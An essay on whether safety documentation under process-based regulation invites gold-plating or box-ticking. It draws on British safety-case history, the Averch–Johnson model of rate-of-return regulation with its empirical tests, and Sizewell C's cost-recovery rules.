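# When safety documentation becomes a cost base rather than a safeguard

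## How safety rules came to rely on documents

Safety regulation limits the harm that companies do to their workers, their customers and the public. Some rules tell companies what equipment to install, and some set limits on pollution or injuries. Others, which Britain in particular has built up since the 1970s, require companies to show that they manage danger well. Companies do this mostly in writing, through plans, risk assessments, test records and arguments that a plant or machine is safe enough, and a regulator bases its decision to approve or refuse largely on these documents. Britain regulates oil platforms, nuclear power stations, railways and military aircraft this way. The companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems have begun to publish similar documents.

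An inspector deciding whether a new oil platform may start production can't measure the risk directly, because no gauge shows the chance that the platform will catch fire next year. She judges the risk by the operator's safety file instead. The operator knows this, so it has a reason to spend money on the file if it wants approval. Some of that money will probably make the platform safer, since it is hard to write a good file without looking closely at the platform, but some may only make the file longer or make it look complete. Whether this kind of regulation is worth having depends on how the money divides, which is an empirical question.

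### Three ways to regulate a fuel tank

Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, sorted rules by the moment at which the state steps in. A company plans, then acts, and its actions have results; a regulator can intervene at any of these stages. Take a haulage depot that keeps diesel in a large steel tank beside a river. A government worried about spills could write any of these rules:

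- A prescriptive rule fixes the equipment: the tank must have a double wall and a valve that stops the flow when the tank is full.
- An outcome-based rule fixes the result: no more than ten litres of diesel may reach the soil or the river in a year.
- A process-based rule fixes the planning: the depot must work out how the tank could leak or overflow, choose precautions, write them down, train its staff in them and keep records.

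Prescriptive rules are the easiest to enforce, because the inspector only has to look for the required valve. But they require too much at some sites and too little at others, and a firm that must buy a particular valve has little reason to look for something better. Outcome-based rules leave the method to the firm, which can then pick the cheapest one that works. *Performance-Based Regulation* (2003) traces this approach back at least to the Code of Hammurabi. Such rules depend on somebody being able to measure the result. Process-based rules also leave the method to the firm, but the inspector checks whether the firm has thought the problem through and followed its own conclusions.

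Coglianese and Lazer call this last kind management-based regulation. In their account, whether a regulator should choose it depends on how much it costs the state to measure results and how similar the regulated firms are, both from site to site and from year to year. If measurement is cheap, an outcome-based rule will work. If the firms all use much the same stable technology, officials can identify a good piece of equipment once and require it everywhere. The case for management-based regulation is strongest where results are expensive to measure and the firms differ.

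By that test the diesel tank hardly needs a process-based rule, since tanks resemble one another and soil samples are cheap. Chemical plants are different. After a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed more than 2,000 people in 1984, American regulators looked for new ways to prevent chemical accidents, and in 1992 the federal workplace safety agency adopted a process-based rule. A firm that handles listed chemicals above set quantities must analyse what could go wrong in each process, rank the processes by factors such as how many workers an accident could affect, and write operating procedures for normal running and for emergencies. It must certify those procedures every year and arrange a compliance audit every three years. The rule covers drug makers, refineries and public wastewater works, and a single list of required valves would probably not suit them all.

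The theory assumes that it costs a firm less than the state to find out how to make the firm's plant safer. But a firm may not search for hazards if it expects the search to cost more than it saves, so compulsory planning makes it search anyway. Some of the precautions it finds will save the firm more than they cost. Others will cost the firm money and benefit only its neighbours. Coglianese and Lazer warn that firms will probably not act on the costly ones unless regulators can get them to include the public's interest in their plans and then carry the plans out. Massachusetts, for example, requires heavy users of toxic chemicals to write plans for using less and to have a state-authorised planner certify each plan, but it doesn't require them to follow the plans.

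The theory also implies that the industries that write the most about safety will tend to be the ones where it is hardest to check the writing against what happens, because regulators turn to process-based rules where they can't cheaply measure results. Officials of the US Environmental Protection Agency, which runs a parallel programme for chemical sites, can still arrive unannounced and check whether a firm is following its own plan. But a firm can follow its plan and still be unsafe if the plan is poor. In *Leashes, not guardrails*, Coglianese and Crum (2025) recommend process-based rules for AI on much the same reasoning, because the technology is varied and fast-moving and its developers know more about it than regulators do.

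### Safety cases, audits, frameworks and ALARP

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence behind it, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. That wording follows the British Ministry of Defence's 2007 standard, which Sujan, Habli and colleagues (2016), in *Should healthcare providers do safety cases?*, take as their definition. The setting matters as much as the system, since a tank that is safe in a fenced yard may not be safe beside a public road. For the depot, a safety case could be as short as this:

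- Claim: the tank will not release enough diesel to reach the river while the depot uses it for road fuel.
- Argument: a large spill could come from overfilling, from rust or from a lorry hitting the tank, and the depot has a working precaution against each.
- Evidence: monthly tests of the shut-off valve, last year's measurements of the tank wall, and drawings of the concrete barrier around it.
- Assumption: nothing else could cause a large spill, and drivers never wedge the valve open.

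Someone at a desk can check that the precautions match the listed causes and that the test records exist. It is harder to check the assumption that drivers don't wedge the valve open, because somebody has to go to the yard and watch them.

Real safety cases nest many arguments like this one inside each other. *Safety Cases*, by Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, traces the practice to the nuclear industry in the 1950s. The explicit structure came in the 1990s, when researchers at the University of York and at Adelard borrowed from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's work on everyday argument. They also devised diagrams that link each claim to its support. Independent assessors usually examine and challenge the finished case. Companies usually keep it confidential, which is one reason outsiders know little about how good these documents are.

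In an audit, someone who didn't do the work checks whether it met stated requirements. For example, the depot's owner might hire an engineer to pick twenty valve tests from the log and confirm that they took place. This shows whether the depot did what its plan or the law required, but not whether the requirement was any good.

A safety framework, a term that comes from AI companies, is a company's published account of which dangers it looks for, how it tests for them and what it will do if it finds them. A framework sets out in advance how the company will treat its systems in general, whereas a safety case is an argument that one particular system is safe.

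All of these documents need some standard of "safe enough", and the British one is ALARP, short for "as low as reasonably practicable". The Court of Appeal gave the phrase its meaning in 1949, in *Edwards v National Coal Board*. A mine owner had to weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble of averting it, and could decline a precaution only if these were grossly disproportionate to the risk. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety in Britain, gives two extreme examples in *ALARP "at a glance"*, a guide for its new staff. Spending £1 million to save five people from bruised knees would be grossly disproportionate, but spending the same sum to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 plainly would not be.

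An ordinary cost-benefit analysis favours a precaution when it costs less than the money value of the harm it would prevent. Under ALARP, the firm has to take the precaution unless it costs more than *d* times that value, where *d* is some number above one that can rise with the size of the risk. Suppose a second shut-off valve would cost the depot £30,000 and prevent £10,000 worth of spills. A cost-benefit analyst would leave it out, but under ALARP the depot has to fit it unless it can show that a cost of three times the benefit is grossly disproportionate. HSE gives no value for *d* in its guide, and warns that there is no simple formula for the whole judgment.

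This standard leads firms to produce a lot of documents. The burden of proof lies on the firm, so it needs a defensible reason for each precaution it rejects, and under the 1949 ruling it must make the calculation before any accident happens. In most workplaces, recognised good practice settles the matter with little argument. If a new technology has no recognised good practice, the firm has to reason from first principles, sometimes with a full cost-benefit analysis.

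### From the second mineshaft to the safety case

In 1862 the beam of a pumping engine broke at Hartley Colliery in Northumberland and blocked the only shaft, and 204 miners suffocated. Two years later Parliament required every seam to have at least two shafts or outlets. Lord Cullen, the Scottish judge whose inquiry did most to spread safety cases in Britain, compared that law with the regulations of 1984 in a lecture, *The Development of Safety Legislation* (Cullen, 1996). The 1984 regulations followed an explosion at a chemical works in Flixborough in 1974 and a toxic release at Seveso in Italy two years later. They required manufacturers who used certain dangerous substances to send HSE a safety case showing that they had identified their major hazards and had adequate controls, but did not prescribe a specific precaution like the second shaft. Cullen reasoned that major accidents often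 come from several faults coinciding and are unlikely to repeat themselves exactly, so a law modelled on the last disaster may not prevent the next one.

The Robens report of 1972 came between those two laws. By then British workplace safety law consisted of 30 Acts and about 500 sets of regulations. Around five million people still had no protection under any of them, according to the historian Mike Esbester. Lord Robens, then chairman of the National Coal Board, led a committee of inquiry which concluded that there was "too much law of the wrong type". According to *Reflections on Robens* (Ashton, 2022), the committee found that a new regulation took five years on average to get from first draft to law, and that in about five out of six accidents reported under the Factories Act, nobody had broken a specific rule. Robens took the second figure to mean that detailed rules did not address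 the real causes, such as poor training and badly organised work. The figure can also be read differently, because it doesn't include the accidents that the rules had prevented.

The committee thought that an ever-growing rulebook encouraged apathy, and wanted those who create risks to take charge of them. Parliament largely agreed, and the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 put a general duty on employers to keep people safe "so far as is reasonably practicable", which amounts to ALARP. Ashton cites research by Chris Sirrs suggesting that the committee had quickly dismissed the Trades Union Congress's view that Britain needed more inspectors and heavier fines.

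The North Sea oil industry lagged behind. The government extended the 1974 Act offshore in 1977, but the Department of Energy, which regulated the platforms, kept to narrow prescriptive rules. According to The Independent, Cullen later found that this had held offshore safety back by "many years". On 6 July 1988, an explosion in the gas compression module of Piper Alpha started fires that destroyed the platform and killed 167 men.

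John Wakeham, the energy secretary, presented the findings of Cullen's inquiry into the Piper Alpha fire to the House of Commons in November 1990 (Hansard, 1990). The underlying causes were failures of communication and weak management control, and senior managers at Occidental, the operator, had been too easily satisfied that all was well. The permit-to-work system, the forms that tell workers which equipment is out of service, was one suspected cause. Wakeham acknowledged that the same system had broken down in an earlier accident, for which the state had prosecuted the company. So Piper Alpha had safety paperwork before the fire, but it seems to have failed in use.

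The department had also inspected it regularly and found a number of deficiencies. Frank Dobson, speaking for the opposition, said that Cullen had judged the inspectors' work "superficial to the point of being of little use", and that the department had eight full-time field inspectors for 217 installations. Wakeham answered that inspector numbers had doubled since 1980, to 60, and maintained that Cullen had not questioned inspection on its own terms. If the old regime failed for lack of staff, more inspectors might have rescued it, but Cullen's main proposal went further and changed what the regulator looked at.

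Under it, each operator would write a safety case covering its management system, its control of major hazards, a temporary refuge for the crew and the means of escape. No new platform could start work until the regulator had accepted its case. The operator would also audit whether its people followed the system, and the regulator would review those audits. The government accepted the report, and the new regulations took effect on 31 May 1993, according to HSE. They also made it an offence for an operator to depart from the procedures in its safety case, which Massachusetts had not done with its toxics plans. This gives operators a strong reason to follow their procedures, but it may also encourage them to write vague ones.

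Sujan and colleagues point out that in Cullen's report, a safety case serves first to assure the operator itself that its systems are safe, and only secondarily to satisfy the regulator. These purposes can conflict, because an engineer who would make the weakest assumption obvious to colleagues has some reason to hide it when writing for the official who decides whether the platform may open.

### Gold-plating and box-ticking

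Critics often conflate two ways that safety documents can go wrong. Gold-plating means spending more than the purpose requires because someone reimburses or rewards the spending. Box-ticking means producing the required documents without doing the work they are meant to record.

The depot's four-line safety case could suffer from either problem. Suppose the owner commissions a 300-page study of the tank, with a computer model of diesel spreading through the soil and a review by a second consultancy, and none of it changes any precaution. If the owner does this because a customer will cover the bill, or because a thick file wins approval sooner, it is gold-plating, even if every page is true. A four-line file can still be box-ticking, for example if nobody has measured the tank wall this year and a clerk copies last year's figures under a new date.

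A British government taskforce reported in 2025 that nuclear regulation had come to involve more process than the risks warranted and that safety cases had grown in volume and complexity, according to the Office for Nuclear Regulation in Innovation News Network's *Reforming nuclear regulation* (2026). Sujan and colleagues cite critics who blame poor safety cases for a "tick-box" approach that contributed to accidents.

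Box-ticking leaves a danger in place while leading the regulator to believe it has gone. Gold-plating wastes money and the time of people who understand the plant, which is often scarcer. Habli and colleagues argue that money spent on a safety case probably comes out of some other safety activity, so an oversized file can make a site more dangerous even when everything in it is correct.

The remedies for box-ticking and gold-plating can also work against each other. A regulator who suspects box-ticking will ask for more proof, which makes the files longer. A regulator who suspects gold-plating may cap their length, and firms could respond by first cutting the raw test results that would have exposed box-ticking. A long file doesn't prove gold-plating, because complicated plants need long explanations, and a firm may also write too much because it fears blame or because officials keep asking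 questions. A charge of gold-plating requires evidence that the firm recovers its money, or gains something else, by spending more.

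## Rate-of-return regulation and gold-plating

American electricity supply can provide that evidence because the law sets which costs a company can recover and how much it can earn on top of them. About three quarters of American customers get their power or gas from investor-owned utilities, private companies with a local monopoly. Customers can't switch to a rival set of wires, so a state commission sets the price, usually through rate-of-return regulation. The company recovers its running costs and earns a set percentage on its capital. In 1962 the economists Harvey Averch and Leland Johnson argued that a company regulated this way will use too much capital. Their result is limited to the use of capital and doesn't show that regulated companies waste money in general, though people sometimes cite it as proof of that.

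### How a rate case sets prices

A commission sets prices in a rate case, a public proceeding that works much like a court hearing. According to Joskow (2007), in *Regulation of Natural Monopoly*, rate cases follow no fixed timetable. The company can ask for one, and so can the commission or a third party such as a consumer group. The commission first works out how much revenue the company needs in a year:

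revenue requirement = running costs + depreciation + (allowed return × rate base) + taxes and other charges

The rate base is the stock of approved capital, such as power lines, substations, repair trucks and offices. Depreciation returns the original cost of each asset to investors in yearly instalments, and the allowed return pays them for the part they haven't yet got back. *Rate of Return Regulation Revisited* (Dunkle Werner and Jarvis, 2025) gives the example of a utility with a rate base of $10 billion and an allowed return of 8%, which may collect $800 million a year from its customers to pay lenders and shareholders. Suppose it also has $1.5 billion in fuel, wages and repairs and $700 million in depreciation and taxes. Its revenue requirement is then $3 billion, and the rest of the rate case determines how to divide that among households, shops and factories.

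The commission can disallow costs it finds unreasonable, and shareholders then pay them. To find such costs, it compares the company with similar ones, hires outside experts and has accountants examine the books. Joskow's examples of what the accountants look for include baseball tickets for the chief executive's family and a large fleet of corporate jets. For capital, the commission asks whether the company's decision to invest was prudent, a standard that Justice Louis Brandeis proposed in 1923 and that most American regulators had adopted by the end of the Second World War. But the company always knows more about its own costs than the commission does, and a substation that is 10% bigger than necessary is probably not as easy to spot as a fleet of jets.

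Setting the allowed return is harder still. Utilities typically raise about half their money from lenders and half from shareholders. The interest on existing debt is on record, but no contract states the return that shareholders would accept. Commissions estimate it with financial models, and each side argues for the inputs that suit it. In the rate cases from 1980 to 2022 that Dunkle Werner and Jarvis collected, electric utilities asked for an average return on equity of 13.2% and commissions granted 12.3%. If the commission sets the return below the true cost of capital, the company can't finance its investments. The lecture notes *The Averch-Johnson Effect* give this as the reason allowed returns typically end up above that cost.

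### The Averch–Johnson model

Suppose a utility pays 6% a year for capital and the commission allows it to earn 8%. An extra $100 million of capital then brings in $8 million a year and costs $6 million, leaving $2 million. If the utility spends more on wages instead, it recovers the wages and earns nothing on them.

Now let this utility choose how to deal with an unreliable stretch of cable. It can employ a repair crew for $5 million a year, or replace the cable for $100 million and do without the crew. Leaving out depreciation and tax, the yearly figures are:

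| | Repair crew | New cable |
|---|---|---|
| Cost to the utility | $5 million | $6 million |
| Charge to customers | $5 million | $8 million |
| Profit above cost | none | $2 million |

The crew is the cheaper way to maintain the power supply, but the utility earns more from the cable. Customers pay $3 million a year more as a result, of which $1 million covers the cable's higher cost and $2 million goes to shareholders.

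Averch and Johnson (1962), in *Behavior of the Firm Subject to External Regulatory Constraint*, turned this reasoning into a model of a monopoly that wants as much profit as the commission will allow. Joskow sets it out as follows. The company uses an amount of capital *K* and an amount of labour *L*, and the electricity they produce brings in revenue *R*(*K*, *L*). Labour costs *w* per unit, and capital costs *r* per dollar each year. The company chooses *K* and *L* to maximise

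profit = *R*(*K*, *L*) − *wL* − *rK*

The commission limits what is left after paying for labour to an allowed return *s* on capital:

*R*(*K*, *L*) − *wL* ≤ *sK*

Here *s* is higher than *r* but lower than the return that the monopoly would earn without regulation. Subtracting *rK* from both sides gives

profit ≤ (*s* − *r*)*K*

The commission's ceiling on profit rises with every dollar of capital, so a company that has reached it can earn more only by holding more capital. It can't add capital without limit, because prices have to cover an 8% return on all of it, and customers buy less as prices rise.

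The model also shows how far the company goes. Let λ be the extra profit that it would make if the commission let it keep one more dollar of revenue. In this model λ lies between zero and one. The standard method for maximising something under a constraint is to subtract the constraint, weighted by λ, from the profit:

*R* − *wL* − *rK* − λ(*R* − *wL* − *sK*)

At the company's best choice, a small change in capital leaves this expression unchanged. Writing *m* for the yearly revenue from one more dollar of capital, that condition is *m* − *r* − λ(*m* − *s*) = 0, which rearranges to

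*m* = *r* − [λ / (1 − λ)] (*s* − *r*)

An unregulated company would stop adding capital when the last dollar of it earned *r*. Because *s* is above *r*, the regulated company keeps adding capital past that point, as though capital cost less than *r*. It gets no such discount on labour, which it treats as costing its true price *w*. With *r* at 6%, *s* at 8% and λ at one half, the company behaves as if capital cost 4% a year. It therefore replaces the cable, spending $100 million to save $5 million of labour a year. That 5% return is less than the true 6% cost of the capital but more than 4%.

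In the model, the distortion gets worse as the commission lowers the allowed return, *s*, towards the true cost of capital, *r*. Revenue of $80 million a year after wages is enough to justify $1 billion of capital at 8%, but about $1.14 billion at 7%. The company earns less on each dollar of capital but can hold more capital, which is still its only way to increase profit. If *s* falls to *r*, the company earns nothing above cost whatever it does, so it has no reason to prefer a cheap method to an expensive one. The lecture notes therefore list as false the popular belief that a lower *s* reduces the distortion.

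Averch and Johnson applied the model to the American telephone and telegraph industry. They concluded that a regulated company also has a reason to expand into other regulated markets, even at a long-run loss, because the capital it uses there raises its total permitted profit. This expansion could drive out rivals with lower costs.

### Capital bias, pass-through and waste

As Joskow points out, the company in this model puts all of its equipment and staff to productive use. Its inefficiency, known as capital bias, lies entirely in the proportion of equipment to staff. The new cable carries electricity well but costs more than the crew would have. An idle turbine or a report that nobody reads would be a different problem.

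The model produces useless spending only if it is changed, and the lecture notes describe one such change. A monopoly keeps its price high by limiting what it sells, so it may not want equipment that adds to output. If it buys equipment that produces little or nothing, or overpays for equipment, the rate base grows while output and price stay the same. This is the purest form of gold-plating, and it works only if the commission allows the purchase into the rate base. The notes mention audits of investment projects as one way to prevent it.

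A utility can also be careless about costs without favouring capital. *When Does Regulation Distort Costs?* (Cicala, 2014) reports that after the oil price rises of the 1970s, many commissions let utilities pass fuel costs straight to customers under an automatic formula. Under such a formula, a fuel buyer who spends a month negotiating $10 million off a coal contract saves customers $10 million and the company nothing. The commission can't see how hard the buyer tried, so it can't reward effort or punish the lack of it. Unlike building too much, overpaying for fuel earns the company no extra profit, but the company has no reason to stop. This may be the more relevant problem for safety documents, since most of what goes into them is staff time.

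### Tests on power plants

Courville (1974), in *Regulation and Efficiency in the Electric Utility Industry*, noted that the model had been discussed for more than ten years without a formal quantitative test. He compared a cross-section of electric power plants and found the prediction "strongly confirmed". Petersen (1975), in *An Empirical Test of Regulatory Effects*, tested the less intuitive part, that the distortion grows as the allowed return falls towards the cost of capital. He used data on costs, input prices and output in electric power production, with three measures of how strict the regulators were, and found that where allowed returns were lower, costs were higher and capital made up a larger share of them.

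Both studies compared plants or companies that differed in many ways besides their regulation. A plant may use a lot of capital because of its age, its fuel or the price of land, and the comparison has to control for all of these. The direction of cause is also uncertain in Petersen's result. A commission that sees costs rising may hold down the allowed return to protect customers. Dunkle Werner and Jarvis found some limited evidence of this in later decades, when commissions tended to approve lower returns at times of high wholesale energy prices. If commissions did the same before 1975, at least part of Petersen's correlation could come from high costs leading to low returns.

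Cicala had a better opportunity because in the late 1990s some states stopped regulating the costs of power plants and others didn't. The reforming states had utilities sell their plants or move them to unregulated affiliates. The plants then had to compete to sell their power, and their owners kept whatever they saved on fuel. Using data on coal- and gas-fired plants in the 48 contiguous states, Cicala matched each plant that changed hands with similar plants nearby that stayed under regulation, then compared how the two groups' fuel prices changed over time. The matched plants had to be close together because shipping is a large part of the price of coal.

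The plants that left regulation paid 12% less for coal than they would have under it. They made up about a quarter of American coal-fired capacity and saved roughly $1 billion a year. Gas-fired plants saved nothing, although they had belonged to the same companies and went through the same reform. Cicala attributes the difference to information. Gas is a uniform product with public prices, so a commission can see at once if a utility is overpaying, and a buyer can't do much better than the market price. Utilities buy coal under confidential contracts, and each plant suits particular kinds of coal, so a utility that pays too much can say its boilers need that coal.

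He also checked whether the saving was just money moving from mine owners to power companies, and much of it seems to have been real. The deregulated plants switched to mines with seams about 30% thicker and 50% closer to the surface, where digging the coal took about a quarter less labour. Politics had probably kept some of the old contracts in place. Among plants that had burned coal from their own state, the deregulated ones increased their purchases from other states by about 25% compared with similar regulated plants, which suggests that commissions had been protecting local mines.

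The evidence on capital bias comes from how coal plants met limits on sulphur emissions. A plant can burn low-sulphur coal or install a scrubber, a machine that removes sulphur from the exhaust gas. Scrubbers cost about $400 per kilowatt of capacity, compared with $1,000 to $1,500 for an entire coal plant. The regulated plants were much more likely to install scrubbers and the deregulated ones to change their coal, as Averch and Johnson would have predicted. But the change of coal accounts for only a small part of the 12% saving. Most of it came from buying coal more carefully, which is evidence that utilities had been indifferent to a cost they could pass on, not that they had favoured capital.

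A coal stockpile is partly fuel and partly capital, since it ties up money until the plant burns it. In *Dynamic Regulatory Distortions*, Jha (2023) modelled how plants buy and store coal, and found that price-regulated plants behaved as if storage were far cheaper than it was for similar plants that sold into a market. He estimated that the distortion cost $1.3 billion a year, or 14% of what the plants spent on coal. Most of that cost came from buying at the wrong times rather than from holding too much.

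The customers of the deregulated plants may not have gained much. The utilities that sold their plants kept the local wires, which stayed under rate-of-return regulation. *Restructuring the Rate Base* (Cicala 2025) compared these utilities with neighbours of similar size that had kept their plants. Nine years after the sale, they held on average $450 million, or 9.5%, more transmission and distribution equipment. Cicala suggests that the savings from cheaper generation went into this equipment, because a utility could add to its wires and charge a return on them without raising customers' total bills. Some of the new equipment may have been worth having, but the comparison can't show whether it was.

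### How much does the allowed return matter?

The largest recent test, by Dunkle Werner and Jarvis, doesn't depend on deregulation. It uses a database of more than 3,500 rate cases covering all the major investor-owned electricity and gas utilities. They first estimated how far the approved return on equity exceeded the return shareholders required. Under their central assumptions, the gap has generally been between two and five percentage points since the late 1990s, while the assumptions most favourable to the utilities put it between half a point and two points over the past three decades. Interest rates fell a long way in this period, but approved returns fell much less.

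They then compared each utility's successive rate cases in each state to see how its capital changed with the gap, removing changes that affected all utilities in the same month. When the gap widened by one point, the utility's capital rose by about 3.4%, and the rate base that the commission approved in the following case rose by about 2.6%. Utilities in the capital sample averaged about $8.3 billion of plant, so one point would mean roughly $280 million more. Running costs showed no clear change, which fits a preference for capital better than a general loosening of budgets, although spending on the operation of local distribution networks rose.

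The journal version, *Rate of return regulation revisited* (2026), gives a range of 2–4%, slightly lower than the 3–4% in the 2025 paper. It also says that a higher return "corresponds to" more capital, whereas the earlier abstract said that it "increases" capital. The more careful wording suits the method because the planned investment could explain the return. For example, a commission that wants new power lines, perhaps for local jobs, may grant a higher return to get them. The data also don't distinguish a utility that builds a new substation from one that takes over an existing substation from another company. In the second case, customers pay the utility a return on the substation, but the country has no more substations than before.

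Petersen found more capital where allowed returns were low, as the strict model predicts, but Dunkle Werner and Jarvis found more where they were high. They present their finding as possible evidence for the Averch–Johnson effect, but it supports the simpler idea that people do more of what pays better. The strict model leaves out the commission's power to refuse an investment. If a utility has to argue for each project, a wider margin makes more projects worth arguing for, which could explain why capital rises with the return.

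Even if the estimate of the extra capital is right, that capital accounts for only a small part of what customers lose. Dunkle Werner and Jarvis estimate that excess returns on the existing rate base cost customers about $6.2 billion a year over three decades. Adding the effect on investment brings the total to $7.2 billion, with a range from $3.1 billion to $10.6 billion. They call the distortion of investment "a largely second order effect" for consumers. As with the cable, most of the money goes to shareholders and relatively little pays for unnecessary equipment. Some of the extra investment may even be useful, if other factors such as slow permitting leave utilities with too little capital.

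Others doubt that researchers have established the effect at all. The lecture notes *The Averch-Johnson Effect* mention a sizeable body of research questioning whether the effect matters in practice, though they describe the evidence overall as broadly suggestive of too much capital. Dunkle Werner and Jarvis report that economists have regarded the evidence as quite weak, citing Joskow's *Regulation and Deregulation After 25 Years*, among others. Many of the studies had small samples, compared different companies at a single point in time, or looked at single plants when the theory is about whole companies.

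Joskow also objects that the model assumes prices follow costs continuously, without any review. Real prices stay fixed, at least in part, until the next rate case, which comes after a little over three years on average in Dunkle Werner and Jarvis's data. If a utility cuts its wage bill by $10 million a year just after a rate case, it can keep about $30 million before the commission lowers its prices. Joskow notes that long gaps between reviews give a company a strong incentive to reduce costs, much as a price cap does.

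But the delay that encourages a utility to save on wages also lets it keep a generous return, and the utility has a good deal of control over that delay. Dunkle Werner and Jarvis found that rate cases last longer when the existing return favours the company, and that each extra year is associated with a 0.14-point wider gap in the return on equity. Allowed returns also rise faster after interest rates go up than they fall after interest rates come down.

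### Health insurers and the 80% rule

The same incentive can appear without a rate base. Since 2011 the Affordable Care Act has required American health insurers to spend a minimum share of their premiums on medical claims: 80% for individuals and small groups, and 85% for large groups. The aim was to lower premiums by limiting what insurers keep for administration and profit. *Cost of Service Regulation in U.S. Health Care* (Cicala, Lieber and Marone, 2017) gives the example of an insurer that collects $100 from individual customers, pays $79 in claims and has to refund $1. If the insurer bargained with hospitals to reduce its claims from $80 to $79, it paid for the bargaining and its customers received the saving.

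The rule caps an insurer's margin as a percentage of premiums, not in dollars. An insurer that collects $100 can keep at most $20, and one that collects $110 can keep $22 if it pays $88 in claims. Cicala and colleagues show that this is mathematically the Averch–Johnson model with a single input. The rule is also blunter than the one for utilities, because the regulator can't disallow a claim as imprudent.

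*Regulating Markups in US Health Insurance* (2019) used yearly accounts from 2005 to 2013 to compare insurers that had already met the threshold before 2011 with insurers that had fallen short of it. Claims at the insurers that had fallen short rose almost dollar for dollar with the shortfall. The increase was 7% in the individual market and 2% in the group market, though the group estimate is imprecise. Premiums didn't change. Relabelling office costs as medical ones can't explain the result, because administrative spending fell by much less than claims rose.

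Customers therefore paid the same premiums while their insurers paid out more on their behalf. The extra spending could mean better coverage, treatment that wasn't worth its cost, or higher prices for the same treatment. Cicala and colleagues don't assess whether the country was better off.

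## Does the utility argument apply to safety documents?

American utilities build too much, and American health insurers pay out too much, because the law lets them keep more money when they spend more. The same reasoning might explain why safety files get so thick, but only if four things are true:

1. The firm recovers what it spends on documents, or gains from the spending in some other way.
2. The regulator can see the documents better than it can see the risk.
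3. A pound spent on documents does more to win approval than a pound spent on reducing risk.
4. Nobody with the power to stop excessive spending objects to it.

If documents are easy to see and cheap to produce, a firm has a reason for box-ticking even when it pays for them itself. Gold-plating also requires someone else to pay, or some other reward for spending more.

### Recovering the cost at Sizewell C

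Sizewell C is a nuclear power station under construction in Suffolk. British electricity customers began paying for it in November 2025, although it won't produce power until the late 2030s. The payments depend on a regulated asset base, the British term for a rate base. Each year the company adds its construction spending to the base, once the energy regulator, Ofgem, has confirmed that the spending was proper, according to Slaughter and May, a law firm that advised one of the investors. During construction the company earns 6.73% a year on the base, on top of inflation (National Audit Office, *Sizewell C*, 2026). The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Notice of Day-1 RAB and Allowed Revenue for the First Charging Year* (2025) put the initial base at about £5.2 billion and capped the company's first revenue at about £1.44 billion. That cap covers November 2025 to March 2027,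 according to Ofgem's *Allowed Revenue for Sizewell C for the First Charging Year*.

At Sizewell C, safety documents count as construction spending. The UK government's *SZC Project Specification* (2025) lists the work whose cost can enter the base, including design studies to support the safety case, the preparation and defence of licences, quality assurance records, consultants who write supporting documents, and the company's payroll, as far as the project needs it. Safety documents are mostly staff time, and a utility normally earns nothing on wages, but at Sizewell C the staff time that goes into a safety study becomes capital and earns a return. The Averch–Johnson model can therefore apply to these documents.

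Suppose the company commissions a £10 million study that changes nothing in the design. If the whole sum went into the base, it would bring in £673,000 a year plus inflation during construction, and customers would then repay the £10 million itself over the station's 60 years of operation. But the government has set a threshold of £40.5 billion for the cost of construction, a little above the company's own estimate of £38.2 billion. Under the UK government's *Electricity Generation Licence* (2025), only half of any spending above the threshold enters the base. If the company finishes below the threshold, half of the saving goes into the base as a reward. Leaving out inflation, the base at the end is therefore

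asset base = £40.5 billion + ½ × (construction spending − £40.5 billion)

so an extra £10 million of spending makes it only £5 million larger. Once the company has passed the threshold, it pays £10 million for something that earns a return on £5 million. The study then makes a profit only if the allowed return is more than twice the true cost of capital. With an allowed return of 6.73%, the true cost would have to be below about 3.4%, and private investors in a nuclear project would hardly accept that. The deterrent is weaker below the threshold, because the full £10 million earns the return until a review after construction.

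The National Audit Office doubts that the incentives are strong enough. Private investors would receive more cash if the cost rose from £40.5 billion to £47.7 billion, the most that the government and investors have committed to fund. They would receive £10.74 billion instead of £9.73 billion (in 2024–25 prices), but about three and a half years later, and their annual rate of return would be up to 1.6 percentage points lower. Investors with better uses for the money would try to prevent the cost increase, but others might not try very hard.

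These figures cover the entire station, and safety documents are presumably a small part of it. The company also has good reason to write few new ones, because Sizewell C copies Hinkley Point C, which the French company EDF is building in Somerset. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Sizewell C Project Summary Business Case* (2026) lists reusing its safety case among the benefits of copying. So the licence clearly entitles the company to recover the cost of safety documents, but that doesn't mean the company is producing too many.

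Cost-plus contracts are a simpler form of recovery. The customer, often a government, pays the contractor's costs and adds a fee. If the fee is 8% of costs, the contractor earns £160,000 on a safety case that costs £2 million, and £240,000 if the same job costs £3 million. A fixed fee removes this reward but gives the contractor no reason to save. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) cites work by Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole which suggests that buyers use cost-plus contracts because they care about quality. Under a fixed price, the contractor keeps whatever it saves by lowering quality in ways the buyer can't see.

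### Gains without reimbursement

A firm that can't pass on the cost of its documents may still benefit from them in court. Under British law, a firm should have weighed its precautions before any accident, so a dated file that shows this is worth money after a fire. The file can also count against the firm if it records a danger that managers knew about and ignored. A firm that writes with a trial in mind may therefore produce a long file that leaves out the most useful findings.

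Documents can also keep out rivals. The economist Matthew Kahn, in *Simplifying the Regulation of Small Nuclear Reactors*, argues that current rules make small reactors less likely to enter the industry, which benefits the larger companies already in it. Kahn would exempt small reactors from the onerous rules if their owners posted a bond. His argument is plausible as arithmetic, since a £50 million application costs £5 million per reactor if a company builds ten and £50 million if it builds one. But the large company benefits because the requirement is high, and gains nothing by exceeding it unless the regulator then comes to expect the same from everyone else.

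Consultants gain more directly because they charge for the time they spend writing the file. A firm that pays its own bills should resist them, but its managers may not know which analyses the regulator will ask for. A consultant who recommends one more will probably sound prudent.

These gains are harder to measure than reimbursement and probably smaller. A firm can only be reimbursed through a price regulator or a customer that has agreed to pay its costs. An oil company that sells at the world price can't raise its price to cover an expensive safety case, and no commission sets an AI developer's prices.

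### A model of measured and unmeasured work

In industries that write safety cases, the documents are almost certainly easier to see than the risk. Holmstrom and Milgrom's paper is about how people behave when one part of their job is easier to see than another. It opens with a proposal to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder. Opponents preferred a fixed wage because they expected teachers to stop teaching whatever the tests didn't cover, such as curiosity and creative thinking.

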